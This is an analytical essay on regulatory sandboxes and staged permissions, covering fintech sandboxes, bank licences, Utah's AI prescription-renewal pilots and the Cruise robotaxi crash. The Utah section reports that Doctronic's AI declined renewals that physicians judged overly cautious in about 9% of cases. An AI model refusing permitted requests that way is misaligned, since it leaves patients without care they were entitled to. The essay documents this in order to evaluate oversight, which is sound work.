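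Getting into the sandbox has become harder. The FCA accepted 172 of the 629 applications it received up to the end of 2023, or 27%. In the year to March 2026 it received 142 and accepted 14, though some may still have been awaiting a decision. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, says the regulator gives priority to firms that can move quickly towards authorisation. The sandbox is therefore meant to lead to a wider permission, and its value to the public depends on how carefully the FCA checks firms before granting that permission.

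### What happened to the firms

The FCA's 2017 *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* says that three quarters of the first group of firms (18 of 24) completed their tests, and about 90% of those (about 16) were heading for a wider launch. Most firms with a restricted authorisation later obtained a full one. These figures don't include how many firms applied for full authorisation and were turned down, so they can't show how hard it is to get.

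eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator’s sandbox have collapsed* reports that 22% of sandbox firms had gone out of business, according to a count by the news site AltFi. In the second group, 9 of 24 had closed. Start-ups often fail, so these figures mean little without a comparison to similar firms outside the sandbox.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) measures how entering the sandbox affected fundraising by 56 start-ups between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA admitted firms in batches, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with those that would enter later. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15%, or $700,000, over the next two years. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox firms and 158 firms of similar age, location and industry that never entered, showed almost the same effect. The later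 version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also found that entry made firms more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

The first comparison is more convincing because the FCA had chosen all the firms in it. In the second, sandbox firms might have raised more money even without the sandbox, since the FCA picks firms that seem promising.

Cornelli and colleagues found that investment rose most in the first two quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, with no statistically significant effect by the fourth. Since a test lasts about six months, much of the money came before anyone had seen a final report. Investors seem to have treated acceptance as a sign of quality and a promise of help with the rules. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from entry, which is consistent with investors valuing that help. A firm may therefore have new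 investors expecting growth before the FCA knows whether the product works.

The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* report lists the funding result among its key statistics. But raising money, surviving and gaining full authorisation measure how well a firm does. A lender that made large profits by confusing its customers could do well on all three. To learn whether the sandbox protects customers, researchers would have to compare complaints, losses and missed payments at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside it, and continue the comparison after the restrictions ended. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged it was too early to judge the effects on consumers.

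### Allen's critique and the case for sandboxes

Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that ten years of evidence shows only that sandboxes help the firms inside them. She also sees deeper problems that better data would not remove. Because firms volunteer and regulators choose among them, regulators learn nothing about firms that already comply with the rules or that claim the rules don't apply to them. An agency that has picked and coached a firm also wants it to succeed, and gets much of its information from that firm.

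Allen also doubts that regulators need live tests to learn about new products. She cites a 2019 report for a United Nations adviser on financial inclusion, which found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandboxes without live tests. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had greatly underestimated the work of running a sandbox.

Allen's best evidence that firms can outgrow a sandbox's limits comes from Canada. In *Sandbox Fictions*, Sarro (2025) studied cryptocurrency trading platforms, which securities regulators had admitted to sandboxes by waiving some rules. The platforms were supposed to leave and comply with the ordinary rules. Instead, regulators kept supervising them through individual waivers long after they had nominally left, and 19 platforms were operating this way when Sarro wrote. The waivers' terms sometimes differed between platforms without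 public explanation.

Allen explains this as a choice between two unattractive options. The platforms still could not comply with the ordinary rules, so enforcing those rules would in practice have closed down businesses that by then had customers and employees. This is an example of time inconsistency. Sarro's assessment is more mixed. He finds that the regulators did reduce the worst danger, that managers would steal or lose customers' assets.

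Supporters reply that the alternatives have drawbacks too. The law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe, whom Allen quotes, argues that a sandbox can adapt to new technology faster than legislation can, and lets regulators find risks in a controlled setting. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* similarly says that working with firms helps it see more clearly where safeguards need to change. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also reports evidence of benefits beyond the participating firms, which partly answers Allen's claim that only those firms benefit.

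Allen's objection to suspending legal protections is stronger against Canada's waivers than against Britain's restricted authorisations, because a British firm that needs authorisation still has to get it, and the restriction then limits what it can do. Without a sandbox, the same firm might have obtained full authorisation and launched to everyone at once. Her warning about regulators who want their chosen firms to succeed applies to both countries. Part of her case against AI sandboxes rests on chatbot errors from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since, but this warning doesn't depend on how good the technology is.

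### Testing AI on real customers

The FCA now has several schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data, computing power and software to develop AI products. It received 132 applications in its first round and supported 23 firms. The original sandbox also takes AI firms, including Count Finance, which tested an app that gives fully automated financial advice.

A newer FCA scheme, AI Live Testing, supports firms as they try out AI in real markets. In the speech *Regulating for growth*, the FCA's chief data officer presented it as part of the regulator's growth strategy (Rusu, 2025). The first group of firms, announced in December 2025, included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

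Unlike a start-up in the original sandbox, these banks already have full licences and millions of customers. Britain has no separate licence for using AI in banking, so a bank that finishes a test doesn't need a new permission to offer the tool to all its customers. The FCA can advise the bank, and can act if the tool breaks general rules on treating customers fairly, but it has no cap to lift. The scheme may still produce better evidence than a bank would gather alone, but the bank largely decides whether that evidence affects how widely it uses the tool.

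### Upstart and its no-action letter

Upstart, an American company whose AI model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate, is an example of a firm that stopped finding its special regulatory terms worth keeping. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued its first no-action letter to Upstart. Bureau staff said they did not at that time intend to recommend action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. According to the CFPB's *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation*, this assurance covered only the model described in Upstart's application, and Upstart accepted conditions meant to reduce the risk to consumers.

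Under the arrangement, Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers than traditional models did, at average rates 16% lower, according to a CFPB report that Upstart publicised. In November 2020 the CFPB issued a second no-action letter, for three years. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) explains that this letter also protected Upstart from action over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, so the company's protection became broader as well as longer. In return, Upstart had to tell the bureau about significant changes to the model before making them.

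On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables. These could lead to discrimination, because a seemingly neutral fact, such as where someone went to university, can stand in for race. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. On 27 May Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which meant it would expire three days later. The CFPB ended the letter on 8 June.

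Several news reports said that Upstart left so that it could change its model without waiting for a review, which is essentially right. The CFPB gave this reason, and it fits Upstart's statement that it needed to keep its model up to date while the economy was changing fast. Upstart also cited the bureau's change of priorities. Banking Dive reported that Upstart made its request three days after the CFPB announced a move away from agreements with individual companies. That move probably made the letter less valuable to Upstart at a time when waiting for reviews was becoming more inconvenient.

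The CFPB had little power to hold Upstart to the review because the letter protected the company from enforcement, and Upstart could lawfully operate without it. Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion in 2021. After June 2022 the ban on discrimination still applied, but Upstart no longer had to give notice of changes under the letter. The company said it would keep testing every update for fairness itself.

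The CFPB also said it had never done the analysis needed to decide whether the model complied with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. After almost five years and two letters, the record showed that more people got loans but had not settled the legal question the letters were about. An agreement like the FDA's change control plans, with permitted changes and pass marks set in advance, might have given Upstart a reason to stay.

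### Bank licences with written limits

Restricted bank licences state their limits more openly. These are the main terms in three countries:

| Licence | Starting cap on deposits | What the bank must do to grow | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mobilisation, from 2013 | £50,000 in total | Complete an agreed list of preparations and satisfy the regulators | Normally 12 months |
| Singapore digital full bank, awarded in 2020 | S$50 million in total and S$75,000 per person | Raise its capital in steps from S$15 million to S$1.5 billion, reach milestones and raise no serious concerns | About 3 to 5 years, as a guide |
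| Australian restricted licence, from 2018 | A$2 million in total and A$250,000 per customer | Meet the full requirements for a bank and, since 2021, launch both a deposit product and one that earns income | 2 years |

In Britain, mobilisation is an optional stage in which a new bank has a licence but can take almost no deposits. The bank uses the time to hire staff, finish its computer systems and raise the rest of its capital. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, then decides with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) whether to lift the cap on deposits. Monzo received a restricted licence in August 2016 and had the cap removed in April 2017. Bank North, a lender to small businesses, received a restricted licence in 2021 but could not raise enough money and closed the following year. Because it held so few deposits, its failure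 did little harm to the public.

Revolut took much longer. It already offered payment accounts in Britain under an electronic money licence, which requires a firm to keep customers' money separate but doesn't let it lend that money as a bank does. Revolut applied for a bank licence in early 2021. Its auditor then reported being unable to fully verify £477 million of Revolut's 2021 revenue. The PRA granted a restricted licence in July 2024, when Revolut had about 9 million British customers. The usual 12 months ended in July 2025, but the cap was still in place at the end of that year.

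The delay became political. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, had tried to arrange a meeting with Revolut and the PRA, and that the governor of the Bank of England had objected. The regulators kept the cap in place after the year was over, even though Revolut was a large company.

**Singapore.** The Monetary Authority of Singapore published its starting caps and capital requirements for digital banks in 2019, before choosing any banks. In December 2020 it awarded full digital licences to the technology company Sea and to a partnership between Grab, a ride-hailing company, and the telecoms company Singtel. The partnership's bank, GXS, began serving customers in 2022. Deposits were initially capped at S$75,000 per customer and S$50 million in total, so 667 customers depositing the maximum would have reached the total cap. GXS at first set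 its own limit of S$5,000 per customer, which left room for at least 10,000 customers. The regulator has since allowed GXS to expand, and its deposits have grown well beyond S$50 million.

Linking deposits to capital limits the harm if the bank does badly. A bank with S$15 million of capital and S$50 million of deposits has S$65 million of assets. It can lose up to S$15 million, or 23% of those assets, and still repay its depositors in full. Capital is therefore a useful criterion for letting a bank expand, even though it doesn't measure how well the bank treats its customers.

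**Australia.** The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) introduced its restricted licence in 2018 to help new banks compete with a few very large ones. Xinja, an app-based bank, received one in December 2018 and a full licence nine months later. It began taking savings in January 2020 at an attractive interest rate and soon held more than A$400 million, about 200 times the cap on deposits under a restricted licence. But it had not started lending, so it had no income from loans to cover the interest, which at 2% would come to about A$8 million a year. In December 2020 it announced that it would return all deposits and give up its licence.

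Since 2021, APRA has required a new bank to launch an income-earning product, such as a loan, as well as a deposit product before it gets a full licence, though the launch can be small. The bank also needs a more detailed plan than before for closing down and returning customers' money. Volt, which got its full licence under the earlier approach in January 2019, failed to raise enough capital and began returning deposits in June 2022. Both banks repaid their depositors, so the harm fell mainly on investors and staff.

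### Which limits worked as precommitments

The starting caps worked best because each was a single published number that a supervisor could check, and a bank could not exceed it by arguing that its case was special. Britain's cap is also easy to defend politically, because a bank with £50,000 of deposits has hardly any customers who would protest if the regulator refused to lift it. Revolut had millions of customers, but they could keep using their existing electronic money accounts while they waited, so refusal was politically easier for the PRA than Revolut's size would suggest.

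But a cap this low produces almost no evidence about how the bank will perform with real customers, so the PRA has to use the bank's plans, systems and staff to judge whether it is ready. Singapore's larger cap gives supervisors an operating record to examine, and raising it in steps resembles the adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Australia's original cap was too low to show how Xinja would cope with rapid growth, and the scheme then removed it all at once instead of raising it in steps.

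The time limits were less reliable. Britain's 12-month limit did not force a decision on Revolut, and Singapore describes its three-to-five-year limit as a guide. Australia's two-year limit was firmer, because a bank that had not qualified by then had to leave. But a deadline can't improve the evidence, and Xinja got its full licence well before its two years ended.

None of the three countries promised to lift the cap automatically. Singapore came closest, because banks knew from the start how much capital they would eventually need, but its regulator could still hold back a bank it was worried about. British regulators agree a list of tasks with each bank, which makes the decision more predictable but still leaves room for their judgement. The FCA's sandbox fixes less in advance, since even the cap and the measures of success are negotiable.

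Regulators were sensible to keep some judgement over banks, whose problems often don't show up in a capital figure. But this means investors have to pay for staff and systems without knowing when the bank can start earning from them. Bank North ran out of money at that stage, and a firm with less money than Revolut might not have survived a wait as long as Revolut's.

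## How Utah widened its AI prescribing pilots

Utah, unlike Singapore's bank supervisor, negotiates the terms of each AI pilot with the company that will run it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the applicant first gives the state a demonstration version of its product to test and attack, and the two sides then settle the contract. The state publishes the signed contracts, so anyone can compare what it required of Doctronic in 2025 with what it required of other companies a year later.

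### What Doctronic agreed to

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The terms of its Utah pilot are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is still called a draft although all the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a patient on a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The attached drug list has 192 entries in nine groups, including heart drugs, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

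A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system compares the label with pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent health changes. If the answers fit the medical guidelines, the system sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The charge is $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

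Human supervision decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no pass marks. In the first phase, Doctronic must measure how many requests the AI approves, how often its prescriptions reach the pharmacy, and how often a reviewing clinician agrees with the AI's decision (the concordance rate). Later phases add requests for a human, customer satisfaction and speed. A concordance rate of 80% would meet the contract's terms, just as one of 99% would. Some measures are also poor guides to safety, because a system that approved every request immediately would do well on approval rate and speed.

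Either Doctronic or the state can end the agreement at any time. The state still has more power over Doctronic than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had over Upstart, because without the agreement Doctronic would lose the state's promise not to treat its AI renewals as unlicensed practice.

Doctronic may not mention the agreement in advertising or the media without the state's written consent, but the state publicized it in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quotes the department's director, Margaret Woolley Busse, praising the AI office for giving such companies "the certainty necessary for them to develop impactful solutions". The contract provides little certainty because the state can end it on any day, but the announcement made ending it more embarrassing for the state.

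Doctronic was open about wanting to expand beyond renewals. In its proposal, which forms part of the contract, it called them "an ideal starting point" and said that its AI could handle much of routine care, including managing chronic conditions. Its main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, written by a team that included both of its chief executives. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old treatment no longer suits a patient, so the study supported Doctronic's plans for expansion more than its request to handle renewals.

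In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, described a more modest next step. He hoped to add drugs the company had left out for safety, such as injectable diabetes and weight-loss medicines, once the system had proved safe. He also said the company had talked to regulators in Arizona. Adding drugs and another state would widen the service considerably, even if the AI never started patients on new treatments.

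### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah released results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of those refusals and considered the rest overly cautious.

By these figures, physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). An unnecessary refusal takes some of the patient's time, while an unsound renewal can do harm. In about 6.5% of all cases, the AI recommended a renewal that the first physician was not ready to approve.

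In those cases the first physician asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the request. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raised the figure from 91% to 97%. This method can only improve the AI's score, because no second physician looked for mistakes among the renewals the first had approved. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. To test that properly, the second physician would have to review a random sample of all the cases.

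The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company's progress depended on how often they agreed with its product. This doesn't make their judgements wrong. The state has since started an independent review.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't say how many cases it included. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals and physicians would have agreed with about 164. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would be about 86% to 94%.

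Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. These made up about 9% of the total, so patients could benefit noticeably. But the extra approvals would come from cases that the earlier version had treated as doubtful, and its record of approvals is little evidence about those. Under the contract, regular updates are expected, but Doctronic does not have to repeat the first phase after a significant one.

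An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covered about the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought they were unlikely to affect ordinary patients. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Because a physician had to authorise every prescription, the lack of reported incidents reflects the combined work of the AI and the physicians.

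### What 250 cases can show

Doctronic's original threshold of 250 patients covered all nine groups of drugs together, or about 28 patients per group if spread evenly. If physicians found no errors in a group's 28 renewals, the true error rate for that group could still be about 10%.

The first 250 patients would have provided weaker evidence about small groups of drugs. For example, only 5 of the 192 listed drugs are blood thinners or similar, but mistakes with them can cause serious bleeding. If patients had requested every drug equally often, about 7 of the first 250 would have been taking one of those five. Seven renewals without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of 35%.

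The later threshold of 250 prescriptions per group lowers the upper bound on the error rate to 1.2% for any group that advances with no errors found. If the groups are the nine on the list, Doctronic needs 2,250 checked prescriptions to advance them all. Each group advances separately, so common drugs can advance before blood thinners do, and a group that few patients use may stay under full review for the whole pilot.

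However, the groups are still broad. The heart group started with about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about 6 per drug, but a few common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs could make up most of them. The group also included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that the state later judged too risky for the pilot. Under the new threshold, 250 renewals, mostly of cholesterol drugs, could have allowed the AI to renew flecainide without a prior check.

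The new threshold also counts prescriptions without setting a minimum rate of agreement between physicians and the AI. In this respect it resembles California's test mileage. The AI office must still approve the move to the second phase and can refuse if physicians have disagreed with the AI too often, but Doctronic does not know in advance what rate of disagreement would lead to a refusal.

The contract requires physicians to check all decisions for 1,000 patients in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare and Dinsmore describe checks on about 10% of cases as soon as the first phase ends. In April 2026, the state described review soon after each prescription, which fits the contract better. If the state has since accepted sampling instead, it has given up most of the evidence that the second phase was supposed to produce. Suppose 5 of 1,000 renewals were harmful and a reviewer would recognise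 each one. A reviewer who checked every renewal would find all five, but one who checked a random 10% would have a 59% chance of finding none.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Doctronic's proposal, however, had presented the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and to shape policy.

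The state refused the next day. The heads of the licensing division and the AI office gave three main reasons in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Physicians were checking every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The state could also change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The officials also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

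The first reason justified not suspending the pilot that day, because suspension would prevent few errors while a physician approves each renewal, and would stop the state from collecting evidence. But that reason doesn't apply to the later phases that the board objected to, in which patients will receive renewals that no physician has seen. The promise to act on missed benchmarks was also weaker than it sounded, because the contract set no passing scores for Doctronic.

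Others shared the board's concern. The consumer group Public Citizen supported suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, asked the board to press for strong safeguards. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*. The analysis found that Utah had meaningful guardrails, but that there was little evidence from before the launch and that questions about who was accountable remained unanswered.

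Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, had argued that renewals were worth testing as a public health problem and as a way to use scarce clinicians efficiently, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported. The state's decision mattered more because the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The board didn't get the suspension it sought, but it gained influence. It set up a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and the office now presents new proposals to that group before approving them. The state has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, and it lists Michelle Mello, who had warned about scope creep, as a member of its health advisory group.

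### Stricter terms for Doctronic

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the state proposed several changes to it. *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) first considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has collected, but not a recent blood test, a new kidney problem or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug.

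The office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and document the reason if they declined both. It decided against a strict requirement, which could exclude the people the pilot was most likely to help. It cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also noted that Utah pharmacists may already provide an emergency refill based on pharmacy records alone.

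The office conceded that this comparison has limits, because missing records matter most in long-term illness. It relied heavily on the claim that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests. But the same memo proposed requiring recent test results before Doctronic could renew chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, or continue certain blood thinners. Some drugs that need monitoring were evidently still on the list, which weakens the case for leaving the records optional.

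For three blood thinners, the office proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit after about 90 days and further reviews twice a year. It also proposed limiting steroids and removing flecainide. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in a headache remedy on the original list.

The memo also dealt with Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company declared that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Someone who had paid only $4 for a renewal could have claimed at most $200. The agreement with the state preserved patients' legal remedies, but the company's terms could have discouraged patients from suing. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its later slides for the board list clearer liability terms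 and better requirements on medical records among the improvements to the pilot.

### Legion, Nolla and the October pilots

Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI can't renew antipsychotics or controlled substances, and it must pass a patient to a clinician at once if it detects signs of suicidal thinking, mania or pregnancy, which the state calls "hard stops."

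In October 2026 Utah announced further pilots covering prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI joined the companies renewing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness received permission for the physical therapy. University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health also signed contracts to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

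Nolla Health's pilot changed the task the most, because its AI is allowed to diagnose mild acne and prescribe a first treatment, though only with low-risk medicines applied to the skin. The table compares its criteria with those for the two earlier renewal pilots.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Diagnose and treat mild acne |
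| Checks before issue | One physician | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Needed to leave the first stage | 250 prescriptions in each drug group, and state approval | More than 98% agreement over 250 requests | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over "hundreds of cases", and state approval |
| Second stage in the published terms | Physicians check the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards | Physicians check the next 1,000 requests afterwards; more than 99% agreement needed | Physicians check prescriptions weekly |
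| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| After a serious adverse event | Company reports it; no automatic return to full review | Company reports it; incidents can lead to audits | Company reports it within 24 hours and returns to full review |

Legion's criteria are the easiest to apply. To pass, physicians can disagree with its system on at most 4 of the first 250 requests. A system that physicians disagree with 1% of the time would have an 89% chance of passing, while one with a 3% disagreement rate would have a 13% chance. Doctronic's published agreement rate of 91% would fail Legion's test, and even the more generous figure of 97% would fall just short. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Doctronic, because its drug list is much more varied and its physicians often asked for more information without judging the renewal wrong. It still shows how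 much it matters that Doctronic has no pass mark.

Nolla must meet a lower concordance rate than Legion, although starting a treatment is normally riskier than renewing one. This seems to conflict with the office's principle of requiring more evidence when the risk is higher. The lower rate is defensible because a mistaken acne cream usually does little harm, and two good doctors may disagree about how severe a case is or which cream to try first. The concordance rate counts those disagreements the same way as dangerous errors, so it should not have to be as high.

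Nolla's rule on hard stops separately addresses dangerous errors, such as prescribing for a pregnant patient. A single missed hard stop is enough to prevent the AI from advancing. But the rule tests the AI only on patients who should trigger a hard stop. If 15 of Nolla's first 300 patients should have triggered one and the AI caught them all, it could still be missing up to 18% of such cases. Outside auditors are supposed to test the guardrails directly, which could supply far more evidence than waiting for such patients to appear.

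The clearest improvement in Nolla's terms over Doctronic's contract is the return to full physician review after a serious event. Doctronic's contract lets the state respond to such an event by demanding more reports, changing the safety plan or ending the agreement, but officials would have to decide to act. Nolla's terms set the first response before either side knows whom it will inconvenience.

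*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah office's contract with Nolla's parent company, differs from Doctronic's contract in other ways. It bars user terms from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI, which suggests the state had learned from Doctronic's terms of service. All parties must sign any amendment to the safety plan, whereas a clause in Doctronic's contract let the office's director amend the plan in writing. Nolla's 12 months start when patients can use the service, but Doctronic's started at signing, more than two months before its launch.

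The publicity rule became looser. Nolla may talk about the agreement without asking first, provided it doesn't imply state endorsement. On the day of the state's launch event, Nolla announced that it had authorisation for what ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) called a pilot programme. Some publicity is useful because patients should be able to find out that a service is experimental. It also helps the company attract customers and investors, who will then want the permission to continue.

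### The end of Doctronic's first year

Doctronic's first term ended in late October 2026. Its contract allows only one extension of up to 12 months, although the state now allows two. The company had to request the extension at least 30 days before the term ended. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the pilot does not renew automatically and that the office must decide whether to continue it.

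It is unclear whether the office extended Doctronic's agreement or moved any group of drugs to the second phase. The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, about two weeks before the agreement was due to end. A state that publishes its contracts should also promptly announce whether it has extended them, since patients otherwise can't tell which rules apply.

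### Which changes were scope creep

Utah made Doctronic's terms stricter by setting a separate threshold for each drug group and removing two drugs. The extra checks on blood thinners would also make them stricter, if Doctronic has put them in place. The state made these changes after doctors and pharmacists publicly criticised the pilot, and it deserves credit for responding within weeks. It also waited to advance Doctronic, although the original contract would have let it do so after 250 patients.

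Legion's agreement extended AI renewals to psychiatric patients, who can be seriously harmed if a system misses a crisis. But the state excluded the riskiest drugs, required a physician to check every early request and set numerical pass marks. Because the safeguards grew along with the risk, this expansion was not scope creep.

Nolla is a harder case because Doctronic's results came from renewals that physicians had checked first, and those results give almost no evidence about whether an AI can diagnose a skin condition. Using them to let Nolla prescribe without supervision would have been clear scope creep. But the added risk in the first stage is small, because two physicians approve each prescription and only mild treatments are available, and Nolla can't produce evidence about its own task until it has some patients. The state will face a more difficult decision when Nolla asks to drop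 the prior checks, because "hundreds of cases" could mean 200 or 900.

A second extension adds up to a year to a pilot. In a company's first phase, the extra time mostly produces more checked cases, but in its last phase, physicians go up to another year without seeing most of the prescriptions. Neither Doctronic's contract nor the office's published answers make an extension depend on a particular result, so a company could get one without better evidence. If the state also replaced Doctronic's full second-phase review with a 10% sample, that would be creep, because it would remove supervision before anyone had tested the AI without it.

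The widest change may come through legislation. On 24 November 2026, the AI office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, posted draft language for a law on clinical AI in general. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the law would divide systems into those that wait for a clinician's decision, those that act first under an approved written protocol, and those that diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". A review would count as meaningful only if a licensed clinician assessed the particular result for the particular patient before the patient received it.

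That definition would stop companies from presenting a glance at a batch of approvals as supervision. The draft would also hold a company responsible as a health care provider and would not protect it from malpractice claims. The office says the text is "not set in stone" and has asked for comments. If the draft becomes law, it will apply to companies that never ran a pilot, so legislators will need results from the pilot stages in which the AI acts before a physician reviews its decisions.

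## What happens when permission has to be cut back

Nolla's terms in Utah, set in advance, require a return to full physician review after a serious event. Few permissions include such a rule, so the regulator usually has to make a new decision to cut one back, and this is harder than granting the permission was. By then people rely on the product, and the firm has hired staff and bought equipment. The regulator also has to admit, at least implicitly, that it made a mistake.

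The burden of proof often moves too. Before approval the firm has to convince the regulator, but afterwards the regulator may have to defend its case at a hearing. In the earlier example, expansion was worthwhile only if the product was at least 80% likely to be safe. Suppose the regulator can withdraw permission only by showing that the product is probably unsafe. A product with a 60% chance of being safe would never have got permission, but it would keep any permission it already had, at an average loss to the public of 10.

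Regulators sometimes act quickly despite these obstacles. California took a driverless taxi company off the road 22 days after a crash, whereas the FDA needed four years to remove a drug that had failed its trial.

### The Cruise crash

In August 2023, a week after the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) allowed Cruise to expand its service, one of Cruise's driverless taxis collided with a fire engine, and the taxi's passenger was injured. Hull (2023) reported that the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

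On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise later said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

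By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) made public. Staff briefed several agencies that day, planning to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City officials saw the video without interruption that afternoon, asked to see it again, and noticed at once that the car had moved with the woman underneath.

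The DMV did not learn of the dragging that day. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage its staff saw ended when the car first stopped. They heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise also did not mention the dragging to the CPUC by phone or in two written reports to NHTSA, although it had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day.

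Cruise was asking the DMV at the time for permission to run more cars. After a meeting on 16 October, a Cruise manager wrote that the DMV wanted to close the matter before moving on to the company's "ramp up plan". A week later another executive asked a political consultant why the DMV had gone quiet about the expansion, and heard that it was considering revoking the permit. A firm has the most to lose from a frank report while it is waiting for permission to expand, which is also when the regulator most needs one.

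On 24 October Cruise's chief executive phoned the DMV's director to plead for another solution, a call he described as a "Hail Mary". The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that morning.

### Why California could act within weeks

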